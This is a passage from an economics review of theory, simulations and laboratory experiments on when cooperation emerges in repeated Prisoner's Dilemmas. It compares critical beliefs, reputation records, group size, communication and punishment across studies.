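### Learners who start from different places

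In a computer simulation from August 2026, the outcome depended on history. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 simulated players on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbors. The players used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff in each situation. Here the situation was the number of cooperators nearby. One time in a hundred, a player acted at random.

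Each player had a reputation between 0 and 1 that rose when the player cooperated and fell when it defected. The better the reputation of a player's neighbors, the more weight the player gave to their payoffs and the less to its own. A player's reputation did not directly affect how others treated that player.

Zhao and colleagues define b differently from this report, where b is the temptation payoff. In their game, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1 + b and the cooperator loses b, so their b is both g and ℓ. For example, their b = 0.42 corresponds to a temptation payoff of 1.42 and an exploitation loss of 0.42.

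For temptation payoffs up to 1.42, the population could reach full cooperation. From about 1.45 to 1.47, the same rules and payoffs led to either cooperation or defection, depending on the random starting conditions. At 1.47, about 80% of the population cooperated at the end of some runs, while in others nobody did apart from random experiments. At higher values, the population ended in full defection.

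In both kinds of run at 1.47, cooperation fell sharply at first because defecting gave a higher short-term payoff. If a large enough cluster of cooperators survived, the reputations inside it rose, neighbors along its edge learned to cooperate, and the cluster spread over the grid. If all clusters shrank, defection took over permanently.

Cluster size affects whether cooperation is worthwhile. A player who cooperates instead of defecting loses g = 0.45, whatever the neighbors do. Each of the four neighbors gains 1.45 in one of its own four games, so their average payoff rises by 1.45/4, or about 0.36. If the player puts weight r on the neighbors' payoff and 1 − r on its own, cooperating is better when 0.36r exceeds 0.45(1 − r), so r must be above about 0.55. A cooperator inside a cluster can reach that weight, but a lone cooperator among defectors cannot because its neighbors have poor reputations.

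A population can also fail to discover that cooperation would work. In the runs that ended in defection, players almost never had several cooperative neighbors, so their estimates for those situations stayed close to their random starting values. In Li and Lukyanov's defecting equilibrium, by contrast, everyone correctly predicts what cooperation would bring.

The simulation is only loosely related to reputation in the earlier models, where players benefit from a good name because others reward it. Players in the simulation cooperate because a trustworthy neighborhood makes them care about their neighbors, which is closer to Hashidate's altruism. The simulation's temptations are also small. Li and Lukyanov's model has only one equilibrium below b ≈ 1.62, so the range in which the starting point matters does not carry over from one model to the other.

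### Does the tipping cutoff work like a critical belief?

The critical belief p* and the tipping cutoff in Li and Lukyanov's model both separate expectations that lead to cooperation from expectations that lead to defection. The critical belief concerns how likely a player thinks a fixed partner is to cooperate, while the tipping cutoff concerns how many strategic members of the next generation a young player with a record expects to cooperate with a clear partner, given that honest players are sure to do so.

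The table compares them as the temptation rises, using δ = 0.9 and ℓ = 0.5 for the fixed partners. The record model uses an honest share of 0.6 and losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average loss is also 0.5.

| Temptation payoff b | Critical belief p* with a fixed partner | Tipping cutoff in the record model | Chance that a clear record brings cooperation at the tipping cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
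| 3 | 7% | 24% | 70% |
| 4 | 8% | 54% | 81% |
| 5 | 9% | 69% | 87% |
| 8 | 20% | 85% | 94% |

Fixed partners who expect to play ten rounds can try cooperating even with very little trust, because the gain from one success outweighs the losses from many failures. A record is useful only once, so a strategic young player must be fairly sure that it will work that one time, and the more she could gain by cheating, the surer she must be. A larger share of honest players lowers the tipping cutoff, whereas the usual form of p* assumes there are none.

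A player whose trust is below p* always defects, whereas just below the tipping cutoff, the strategic players with the smallest losses still cooperate.

The selection arguments apply to the tipping cutoff only by analogy. Li and Lukyanov note that their cutoff resembles the boundaries in the selection literature, but say that they did not carry out a full analysis of this kind because their model has no process of mistakes. Its populations are also infinitely large, so independent mistakes would average out and never push a whole generation across the cutoff. If mistakes could move a community between the two corner equilibria, universal defection should be easier to leave when the cutoff is below one half. With an honest share of 0.6, the cutoff is below one half when b is below about 3.8, so noisy learning would seem to favor cooperation at b = 3 and defection at b = 4.

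Private doubts do not select an equilibrium either. Exploitation losses in the model are already private, but one player's loss contains no information about anyone else's. In a global game, players receive signals about something that affects everyone, so a player with a discouraging signal expects others to have received one too. Those signals could be about the honest share. With b = 3, universal defection is the only equilibrium when the share is below one half, and universal cooperation is the only equilibrium when it is above two thirds. If young players had slightly different estimates of the share, each would have to guess how the next generation's estimates compared with her own. Li and Lukyanov instead assume that everyone knows the share, so both equilibria remain between these two values.

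## Which equilibrium do people reach with a fixed partner?

For fixed partners, several theories put the dividing line between cooperation and defection at a critical belief p* of one half. Experimenters can test this prediction because they choose b, ℓ and δ.

In the usual design, pairs of subjects play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. After each round, the partnership continues with probability δ. When it ends, each subject gets another partner from the same room and starts again with the same payoffs, knowing nothing about the new partner's past. A session contains many partnerships, so experimenters can see how behavior changes over the session.

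Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects under 32 combinations of g (the extra gain from cheating, b − 1), ℓ and δ. Two thirds of the choices come from experiments that one or both of them ran, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

### Beginners and experienced players

Early experiments suggested that the prospect of future rounds had little effect on cooperation. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had subjects play one partnership against a programmed opponent under each set of conditions. First-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% when δ rose from 0.105 to 0.895. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the later data to estimate how subjects would play the same game, where g and ℓ are both 0.5, after more practice.

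| δ | Critical belief p* | First partnership | Seventh partnership | Fifteenth partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 0.06 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Players respond weakly to δ as beginners and strongly once they have experience. Practice lowers cooperation in the first row, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, and raises it in the last row, where a 6% chance of a cooperative partner is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. In the middle row, which lies exactly on the risk-dominance threshold, cooperation stays near one half. These numbers come from a fitted curve, so the exact match in the middle row may be partly luck.

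Both payoffs also matter more as players gain experience. Raising g by 1 lowers first-round cooperation by about 8 percentage points in the first partnership and 16 in the fifteenth. Raising ℓ by 1 lowers it by about 6 points at first and 14 later. The condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium does not contain ℓ, so players must be worrying that their partners might not cooperate.

One experiment in the survey, from *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), shows the change within single sessions. Each of its 266 students played between 23 and 77 partnerships. A player always earned 50 points for cheating a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for being cheated. Mutual cooperation earned each player 32, 40 or 48 points, so in the units used here b was 3.57, 1.67 or 1.09 and ℓ was 1.86, 0.87 or 0.57. The table shows how often subjects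 cooperated in the first round of a partnership.

| b | δ | Critical belief p* | First partnership | Average over all partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.57 | 0.5 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 3.57 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 1.67 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 1.09 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first partnership, p* barely predicts who will cooperate. Subjects with b = 3.57 started at 34% cooperation whether or not cooperation was an equilibrium. Over the whole session, cooperation follows p* closely, with only the second and third rows out of order.

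### When cooperation is possible but does not happen

The survey data also show how often subjects cooperated in the first round on either side of the two theoretical thresholds.

| Condition | First partnership | Seventh partnership | Fifteenth partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| p* is above one half | 36% | 16% | 20% |
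| p* is one half or less | 54% | 56% | 63% |

About half of the experienced subjects in the second row defected, whereas cooperation would be close to 100% if players always found the best equilibrium. In the 2011 experiment, when cooperation was an equilibrium but p* was above one half, cooperation at the start of new partnerships fell from 31% in the first ten rounds of a session to 22% in rounds 111 to 120. These subjects were learning to defect although they could have sustained cooperation. When p* was below one half, cooperation rose from 47% to 71% over the same period.

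A p* below one half does not guarantee cooperation either. In an experiment with δ = 0.875 and g and ℓ both one third, p* was about 5%, and 86% of subjects cooperated at the start of the seventh partnership. In another with the same δ but g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, p* was 35%, and only about a third cooperated at that point. Below one half, cooperation rises gradually as p* falls, by about 9 percentage points for every 10-point drop in p* in the seventh partnership and 11 in the fifteenth. Above one half, cooperation is rare, and p* has no clear effect on experienced players.

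The calculation of p* assumes that people either always defect or play grim trigger, and most subjects' plans were close to one of these. Researchers estimated subjects' plans from their choices, or asked for them, under 17 combinations of payoffs and δ. In 15 of the 17, most plans were always defecting, grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which has the same p* as grim trigger.

For the largest temptation in the 2011 experiment, b = 3.57 with ℓ = 1.86, the survey covers four values of δ.

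| δ | Average number of rounds | Critical belief p* | First-round cooperation in the seventh partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.81 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.22 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.10 | 60% |

Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 made cooperation an equilibrium but increased the cooperation rate by only five percentage points. A majority cooperated only at δ = 0.95, where partnerships lasted 20 rounds on average, far more than the 5.4 rounds that risk dominance requires. The rate there was about 60%, a rough figure because only 36 subjects played at that δ.

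At δ = 0.9, 30% of subjects cooperated, more than the 22% needed to make cooperating worthwhile. Anyone who knew this would have done better to cooperate, so we would expect cooperation to grow with practice. The plans subjects chose when the experimenters asked for them are consistent with this. At δ = 0.75, 47% chose to always defect, compared with only 14% at δ = 0.9.

### How one partner affects the treatment of the next

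Subjects' experience in earlier partnerships affects how they play with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a partnership if their previous partner had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a partnership of 15 rounds than after one of 5, although the length was random. In one experiment, most subjects gave exactly the right average when asked how long partnerships would last. The length of a partnership may therefore affect how valuable cooperation seems to them more than how long they expect the next partnership to be.

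The previous partner's effect was largest, at 34 points, in the 2011 sessions with b = 1.67 and δ = 0.75, where p* is 0.27. Subjects seem to treat each partner as a sample of the whole group. If most people's expectations start near p*, a few lucky or unlucky early meetings could therefore send a group toward cooperation or defection. In that experiment, p* was below one half in nine sessions. Cooperation was higher in the last partnership than in the first in six of those sessions and lower in three.

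### More than one partner

If people hold back because they doubt their partner, cooperation should be harder in larger groups. Boczoń and colleagues tested this with 252 students in groups of two, four or ten, with δ = 3/4. Each player earned $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. In one version, a player who defected while all the others cooperated earned $29, and a player who cooperated while someone else defected earned $2 (b = 2, ℓ = 1). In the other version, these payoffs were $21 and $10 (b = 1.11, ℓ = 0.11). After each round, players learned only whether all the others had cooperated.

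The critical belief that all the others will cooperate is 1/3 in the $9 version and 1/27 in the $1 version. If players think the others decide independently, the critical belief about each one is 33% for pairs at $9 and groups of four at $1, and 69% for groups of four at $9 and groups of ten at $1. Boczoń and colleagues chose the dollar amounts and group sizes to produce these matches. If players instead think the others will all do the same thing, group size should make no difference.

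Subjects played 20 partnerships, and the table covers the last five.

| Group | Trust needed in each other player | First-round cooperation | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 players, $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 players, $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 players, $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

At $9, going from two players to four nearly eliminated cooperation. In later rounds, pairs at $9 and groups of four at $1 cooperated at similar rates, as they should if players think the others decide independently. These rates were also close to those in the two-player survey data, which imply that people cooperate in 37% of later rounds for a p* of 33% and in 16% for a p* of 69%. Only the groups of four at $9 were far from the implied rates, and their experience was discouraging, since all four players cooperated in only one of 1,145 group rounds.

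First-round cooperation fits less well. Groups of four that risked $1 on a failed attempt began by cooperating much more often than pairs that risked $9, although each player needed the same level of trust. Likewise, groups of ten at $1 began by cooperating more often than groups of four at $9. Players lose little by trying when a failed attempt costs $1, but cooperation by most members is not enough. If each of four players independently cooperates 79% of the time, all four do so only 39% of the time. In the last five partnerships of the groups of ten, a third of the players began by cooperating, and no group ever had all ten members cooperating.

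Boczoń and colleagues also made the group's task easier. They kept groups of four and the $9 payoffs but counted a round as successful for a player if at least one other member cooperated, so two cooperators were enough for everyone to succeed. This gave each player a reason to let the others cooperate instead. Her cooperation made a lasting difference only if exactly one of the three others cooperated. If she thinks each of them cooperates with probability 20%, the chance that exactly one does is 38%. It would have to be 44% to make her cooperation worthwhile, and no other probability makes it worthwhile. Cooperation fell to 23%, compared with 47% in pairs. At least two members cooperated in only 26% of rounds, while pairs succeeded in 36%, even though both players had to cooperate.

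### What talking can do

The groups of four at $9 had a cooperative equilibrium but almost never reached it. In another treatment, Boczoń and colleagues let such groups play ten partnerships in silence and then exchange free-form messages before each of the next ten. First-round cooperation rose from 3.5% without chat to almost 100% with it (95% in the paper's introduction, 98.8% in its results). In later rounds, cooperation was about 80% with chat and 0.6% without.

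Messages changed neither the payoffs nor δ, so they must have worked by changing what players expected of each other. With chat, how much trust a player needs no longer predicts what groups do. Boczoń and colleagues conclude that this measure applies only to people who have to coordinate without talking. The players who failed to cooperate without chat understood the game well enough to cooperate once they could talk, so confusion is unlikely to explain their failure.

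Chat did not help sustain cooperation at δ = 1/2, the critical discount factor for b = 2. Cooperation is barely an equilibrium there, and a player must be completely certain that all the others will cooperate before risking it. With chat, 30% cooperated in the first round, but only 4.4% did in later rounds. Groups could promise to cooperate, and some members kept the promise at first, but nobody had a reason to continue.

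### Does a cooperative past help?

Boczoń and colleagues ran two further treatments in which the group size changed from two to four, or from four to two, after ten partnerships at $9. In the long run, subjects in both behaved like people with no such history, although past cooperation could in principle have the same effect as a conversation, since people who have cooperated before may expect each other to continue. Subjects who moved from pairs to fours kept cooperating at first, but by the last partnership their first-round cooperation rate was 17%. Among subjects who moved from fours to pairs, the rate rose at once from 18% to 60% and stayed there.

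Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, studied precedent directly. They divided 140 students into 14 groups of ten and randomly re-matched pairs within each group after every round. Players had no records and didn't know whom they were meeting. Play continued with probability 5/6. In theory, contagion could still support full cooperation, because in a group of ten, defection would soon spread back to the player who started it.

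Groups played about 30 rounds with one value of b, about 30 with another, and then returned to the first. The exploitation loss was always 1. When b is below 1, the game is a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in each stage.

| Values of b in the three stages | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
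| 2, then 0, then 2 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 0, then 2, then 0 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 1.5, then 0.5, then 1.5 | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| 0.5, then 1.5, then 0.5 | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Behavior depended almost entirely on the current payoffs rather than on the order of the games. Full cooperation never survived the change to a Prisoner's Dilemma. When groups that had cooperated 99% of the time moved to b = 2, subjects expected 49% of the others to cooperate in the first round, and 40% did, but cooperation then collapsed. Defection carried over in two of the 14 groups, both with the more similar payoffs of 0.5 and 1.5. One began with the Prisoner's Dilemma and then hardly cooperated in the Stag Hunt either. The other had already started defecting in the Stag Hunt and kept doing so.

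These results fit poorly with theories in which a temporary change has a lasting effect. In Li and Lukyanov's record model, two generations with more honest members are enough to move a community permanently from defection to cooperation. In the first row of the table, a long period of almost full cooperation had no visible effect after b returned to 2. But Duffy and Fehr's subjects had no records. Cooperating did not give them a reputation that others would reward, so little except optimism could carry over, and one bad round with a stranger could destroy that optimism.

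### What do players expect of each other?

All these explanations rely on what people expect, which their choices alone do not reveal. Two experiments asked subjects about their expectations. Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used the payoffs of the 2011 experiment with δ = 0.75. Their 394 subjects chose one of ten complete plans for each of 25 partnerships. Before the first partnership, they also estimated what share of the others would choose each plan, and were paid more for accurate estimates.

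When b was 3.57, 68% of subjects chose plans that begin with defection, compared with 30% when b was 1.09. Subjects' estimates of others' behavior were fairly accurate on average but varied less with the payoffs than the behavior did, so they were too optimistic when the temptation was largest. At every level of temptation, more optimistic subjects cooperated more. About a quarter of subjects chose the best of the ten plans given their own estimates, and half chose a plan whose expected payoff was within about 3% of the best.

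Optimists might cooperate because they expect cooperation, or they might expect cooperation because they assume others are like themselves. Gill and Rosokha think the second explanation is probably partly right, although most subjects expected no more than a fifth of the others to choose the same plan as they did. Optimism also predicted much later choices. Among subjects who had made the same first choice and met similar previous partners, those who had initially expected 10 percentage points more cooperation were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to begin later partnerships by cooperating.

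Subjects who scored high on a survey of trust reacted more strongly to partners who cooperated, while those who scored low reacted more strongly to partners who did not. The expectations of two people who meet the same mix of partners can therefore move further apart.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked subjects in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, starting after four partnerships played without this question. The payoffs correspond to b = 2 and ℓ ≈ 1.42. Some subjects played partnerships of exactly eight rounds, and others played partnerships that continued after each round with probability 7/8 and so lasted eight rounds on average.

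The estimates show that subjects look ahead. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, subjects who knew that the eighth round was the last put the chance of further cooperation below 60%. Subjects with the same history in open-ended partnerships put it above 95%. They could not have differed in this way if they had based their expectations only on past rounds.

In open-ended partnerships, experienced players underestimated how often others would cooperate in the first round. About 80% cooperated, 11 percentage points more than the players expected. Among those who thought their partner more likely to cooperate than defect, 94% cooperated, compared with 39% of those who thought defection more likely. For these payoffs, the critical belief, meaning the probability of the partner cooperating above which cooperation is the better choice, is about 19%. Many of the pessimists who defected would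 therefore probably have done better by cooperating.

Pessimism can last because subjects rarely see what would correct it. Two partners who always cooperate never find out whether the other would have forgiven a defection. Someone who defects from the start sees how partners react to defection, but not how long they would have cooperated with someone who cooperated. Aoyagi and colleagues found that differences in beliefs persisted through the session and that most subjects' plans were good replies to their own beliefs. Such a group is not in any of the equilibria that theory describes, because those require everyone's beliefs to be correct.

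### From partners to strangers with records

In the experiments with fixed partners, a player's bad reputation is known only to the victim and ends with the partnership. None of the estimates collected in these experiments concern how a third person will treat someone with a good or bad record. A strategic young player in Li and Lukyanov's model has to predict this.

That player must also expect about 77% of the next generation to cooperate with her when b = 3.57 and the honest share is 0.6. Laboratory subjects rarely cooperate when p* is above one half, so they seem unlikely to take that chance. But p* and the 77% measure different expectations, and the laboratory limit of one half may not apply to cooperation based on records.

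Laboratory subjects also learned to respond to δ over many partnerships, while a person in the record model makes only one decision that matters, in youth. If real newcomers behave like beginners in the laboratory, who cooperated 34% of the time at b = 3.57 whatever the value of δ, they may respond little to the future value of a good reputation unless they learn from older colleagues. The 12-point effect of the previous partner shows that people do generalize from one stranger to the next, and the account of how a community drifts away from its tipping cutoff depends on a similar process.

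Conversation is harder to transfer to a trade that new people keep joining. Members of the groups of four could talk to everyone whose cooperation they needed. A junior supplier can talk to current buyers, but not to the people who will enter the trade later and read her record, and agreements made before they arrive do not bind them.

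## What happens when strangers can see each other's records?

Experimenters can study how strangers respond to a good or bad reputation by giving subjects a new partner every round and varying what they learn about that partner's past. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments, both with a modest temptation to defect.

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) paid students 20 cents each for mutual cooperation, 10 cents each for mutual defection, 30 cents for cheating a cooperator and nothing for being cheated. In the units used here, b = 2 and ℓ = 1. Subjects met a random member of their group each round, and the game continued with probability 0.9.

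Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, put subjects in groups of four and continued each game with probability 0.95 after every round. The payoffs were 25, 10, 30 and 5 points in the same order, so b ≈ 1.33 and ℓ ≈ 0.33. After each game, subjects moved to a group of people they had not played with before.

| Experiment | Group | What subjects learned about a partner's past | Cooperation over all rounds |
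|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | Nothing | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | The partner's last action | 17% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | The average payoff in the partner's last meeting | 18% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | Nothing | 15% |
| Duffy and Ochs | Fixed pairs | Everything in that partnership | 55% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | Nothing | 24% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | Nothing | 59.5% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | Everyone's actions, without names | 59% |
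| Camera and Casari | 4 | Everyone's actions, with ID numbers | 81.5% |

Because of contagion, full cooperation was an equilibrium in both experiments even when subjects knew nothing about their partners. The differences between the rows therefore show how subjects' behavior varied when full cooperation was always an equilibrium.

### Cooperation without any record

In Duffy and Ochs's groups of 14, 43% of subjects cooperated in the first round when they knew nothing about their partners, which was not significantly different from the 48% who did in fixed pairs. The gap widened with experience, and in the second half of the sessions cooperation was 4.5% among strangers and 63% in fixed pairs. A few subjects tried to restart cooperation whenever a new game began, but fewer did so as the session went on. Groups of six did not cooperate significantly more than groups of 14, although the effects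 of a defection get back to the defector sooner in a smaller group.

Duffy and Ochs also switched two groups from fixed pairs to changing partners midway through a session. Cooperation collapsed at once, much as it did when Duffy and Fehr raised the temptation to defect.

These results bear on whether medieval trade fairs depended on private institutions that kept track of merchants' reputations, as some economists have argued. Ellison pointed out that contagion could in theory have made such institutions unnecessary, but Duffy and Ochs's subjects failed to cooperate through contagion, even in groups far smaller than a fair.

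In Camera and Casari's groups of four, cooperation without records rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. Dal Bó and Fréchette doubt that contagion explains much of this, because the temptation to defect was so small that many people would cooperate even in a single meeting. They also report an estimate that 34% of strategies in these groups were to always cooperate, which doesn't help enforce a norm because players who do this never punish anyone. Another 34% were grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

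That estimate comes from *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2012), which also found that participants did not get better at coordinating on cooperative strategies as they gained experience. When Camera and Casari raised the group size to 14 and kept the payoffs the same, cooperation fell to 24%.

### Why the last action helped so little

The version in which Duffy and Ochs showed each partner's last action comes closest to a one-bit record. Cooperation was 17%, against 7.5% without that information, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing the average payoff from the partner's last meeting had a similar effect, which was significant. An average of 20 cents meant both players had cooperated, 10 cents meant neither had, and 15 cents meant one had defected, though subjects couldn't tell which.

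The last action seems to be a poor record because each defection leads to another in the next round. Suppose that everyone cooperates with a partner who cooperated last time and defects against one who defected. If eight of the 14 defected in the last round, each of the eight now meets a partner who defects, so there are eight defections again, and the number never falls. If one member of the group always defects, the number rises by one each time that member meets someone who cooperated last time, until everybody defects.

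A record of a player's last action is first-order, so unlike Li and Lukyanov's stigma, it does not distinguish punishers from cheats. Duffy and Ochs's payoffs were also unfavorable to cooperation with such a record. In Clark and colleagues' theory of large populations, when b = 2 and players see records of each other's own actions, cooperation requires ℓ to be above 2, but Duffy and Ochs used ℓ = 1.

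An earlier experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000) used a temptation of b ≈ 1.83, groups of 10 to 14 and a continuation probability of about 0.89. Subjects could decline to play and take the payoff of mutual defection. Disclosing parts of a partner's history raised cooperation significantly, because subjects cooperated more often with people who had cooperated before. However, according to Duffy and Ochs, cooperation declined with experience whether subjects saw more of the history or less. The option to refuse, which in theory lets players punish a cheat without defecting, did not prevent this decline.

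People respond to good reputations even when theory gives them no reason to. Duffy and Ochs describe a game with a known end in which one player in each pair could give the other a large payoff at their own expense. Subjects gave much more often when their next partner would see a score of their past conduct, at least when giving was expensive. The only equilibrium that survives reasoning backward from the last round is never to give. Since records can raise cooperation in the laboratory even when no cooperative equilibrium exists, a higher rate with records does not by itself show that subjects have reached one.

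### Names matter more than totals

In one of Camera and Casari's versions, each subject saw a list of all the actions in the group, in random order and without names. In theory this makes cooperation easier to sustain. If everyone responds to any defection in the group by defecting forever, a cheat loses all future cooperation at once, and the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/b = 0.25. If defection has to spread from person to person, the critical discount factor is 0.443. The list barely changed behavior, with cooperation at 59% with it and 59.5% without it. Camera and Casari attribute this to subjects' dislike of punishing people indiscriminately.

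Cooperation rose to 81.5% when the list included ID numbers, which let subjects look up what a partner had done to them and to others. In the first round, all four members cooperated in 54% of groups, compared with 36% when subjects saw no records.

Part of this effect has little to do with reputation among strangers. After any given round, a subject could expect 19 more, and would meet the same person in a third of them, or about six times. Anyone who could recognize a cheat could simply retaliate in person. Cheating gains 1/3 and costs 1 at each later meeting with the victim, so this alone deters cheating if

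(1/3) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/3,

which means δ ≥ 0.5, well below 0.95. In Duffy and Ochs's groups of 14, by contrast, a subject could expect to meet the same person again only 0.7 times. With a gain of 1 from cheating, personal retaliation would not have been enough there even with names.

Camera and Casari concluded that the average subject retaliates against people who cheated her and mostly disregards what a partner did to others. Dal Bó and Fréchette reached a somewhat different view by looking only at the second round, when subjects' own behavior had not yet influenced their partners much. They separated subjects who met the same partner again from those who met a new one.

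| Partner in round 2 | Cooperation if that partner had defected in round 1 | Cooperation if that partner had cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The same person as in round 1 | 40% | 96% |
| A different person | 62% | 89% |

Subjects who met a new partner responded to how that person had treated someone else. The gap was 27 percentage points, about half the 56-point gap for a partner they already knew.

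This gap means that defecting in one round makes the next partner 27 points less likely to cooperate. With these payoffs, a partner's cooperation is worth 1.33 to a player, whether the player cooperates or defects. The expected loss from defecting is therefore 0.36, or 0.34 after allowing for the 5% chance that the game ends first. Defecting gains 0.33, so a single stranger's reaction was just enough to cancel the gain, and later partners could add to the loss.

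The same gap would not deter defection if the temptation were larger. Li and Lukyanov's threshold of 1 − 1/b assumes that nobody cooperates with a known cheat. If some people do, the difference between the rates of cooperation with cooperators and with known cheats must exceed 1 − 1/b, which is 25 points at b = 1.33, 50 points at b = 2 and 67 points at b = 3. If subjects still cooperated with 62% of the people they knew to have defected, the difference could be at most 38 points, which is too small at b = 2 or b = 3. They might be less forgiving if they lost more by being cheated.

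An experiment by Kusakawa and colleagues (2012), which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, is closer to the junior supplier's situation. Two people played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and then one of them, chosen at random, played a repeated game with a third person. The third person was significantly more likely to cooperate with someone who had cooperated in the single game. The first two players apparently expected this, since they cooperated more often when the third person could see their choices.

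Records also help when people can leave their partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in Honhon and Hyndman (2015), the option to end a partnership and start again with someone new lowered cooperation. Certain reputation systems restored it, and the most effective one showed objective information that stayed with subjects from one game to the next.

### Punishing without defecting

Camera and Casari tried another remedy for the problem that players defect both to cheat and to punish. In groups of four without records, they let subjects pay 5 points to take 10 points from the partner they had just played. Players who care only about their own money would never do this, because they gain nothing from it. Yet subjects who had cooperated and been cheated paid to punish 58% of the time, and cooperation rose from 59.5% to 74%.

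Punishment did more to keep victims cooperative than to reform cheats. Cheats cooperated in the next round 34.5% of the time after a punishment and 24% of the time without one. Victims who punished cooperated afterward 75.5% of the time, compared with 47% for those who did not. Some of that difference may reflect the sort of people who choose to punish. The punishments also used up much of the benefit. Groups earned 65% of the possible gains from cooperation with punishment, only slightly more than the 59.5% they earned without it, and less than the 81.5% earned by groups who saw ID numbers.

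### How many people are honest?

Duffy and Ochs ran three extra sessions that indicate how common honest players are. Before playing with changing partners, 42 subjects each stated how many of the other 13 people would have to cooperate in a single game before they would too. The computer carried out this plan for one person in each pair, so the choice had consequences.

A third of the subjects said they would never cooperate. Only one said they would cooperate whatever the others did. The rest were conditional cooperators, and half of these wanted at least eight of the other 13 to cooperate first.

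We can use these answers to work out which levels of cooperation could last. If all 13 others cooperated, two thirds of subjects would want to cooperate. If only eight of the 13 did (62%), about a third would. At both levels, fewer people want to cooperate than already do, so cooperation should unravel, as it does below the tipping cutoff in the record model. Cooperation did unravel, falling from 26% in the single game to 4% in the rounds that followed. Subjects' plans, combined with their forecasts of others' behavior, correctly predicted 89% of their later choices.

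Conditional cooperators are not quite Li and Lukyanov's strategic players, since these subjects would have earned more by defecting in a single game however many others cooperated. But their behavior depends on expectations in the same way, and they outnumbered unconditional cooperators by 27 to one. At b = 1.33, by comparison, unconditional cooperation made up a third of the strategies Camera and colleagues estimated. The methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the share of honest players may well shrink as the temptation grows. If it does, raising b would hurt cooperation both by raising the tipping cutoff directly and by removing honest players, whose presence lowers the cutoff.

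### Did groups in the same treatment end up in different places?

If a treatment has two lasting equilibria, some groups should end with high cooperation and others with almost none. Duffy and Ochs's three sessions in which subjects saw their partner's last action diverged somewhat. In two of them, 36% of subjects cooperated in the first round, but in the second half of the session one group cooperated 27.5% of the time and the other 7%. The third started at 57% and ended at 11%. None of the three approached the rates in fixed pairs, so it is hard to say that any of them reached a cooperative equilibrium.

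Camera and Casari's data are richer because each treatment had 50 groups. When subjects saw ID numbers, 38% of groups cooperated more than 98% of the time. Since the average across all groups was 81.5%, the remaining groups must have averaged about 70%, far from universal defection.

Cooperation varied more in the groups without records. All four members cooperated in 28% of rounds, and none did in 14%. Full cooperation continued into the next round about 86% of the time, and full defection about 71% of the time. Two stable equilibria would produce this persistence, but groups with exactly two cooperators also stayed at two about 65% of the time, and a group near a tipping point should move away from it. A mixture of habitual cooperators and habitual defectors explains this better, and Camera and colleagues found that systematic defection did not crowd out systematic cooperation.

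### What a direct test of the tipping cutoff would need

None of these experiments meets all the conditions under which Li and Lukyanov's model has both corner equilibria. The model requires b above 2, and all three temptations are 2 or less. Duffy and Ochs's one-bit record is first-order. No experimenter fixed the share of honest players, on which the tipping cutoff depends.

An experimenter could create the conditions directly. With b = 3, mutual defection could pay $2, mutual cooperation $4 and cheating a cooperator $8. A cheated cooperator would get between $0 and $2, a loss of 0 to 1 in the model's units, and each subject would know only their own amount. Each subject would play one partner when young and another when old, and the second partner would see a flag only if the subject had cheated a cooperator. Computer players could follow the honest rule, as programmed opponents did in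 Roth and Murnighan's early experiment.

The number of computer players has to allow for some human subjects behaving honestly too. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, about a fifth of second movers returned cooperation in a round they knew to be the last. If 60% of players are computers and a fifth of the humans behave like them, the honest share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. At b = 3, universal defection stops being an equilibrium when the honest share reaches two thirds, so there would be no tipping cutoff to find. With 50% computers, the honest share would be 0.6 and the predicted cutoff 24%.

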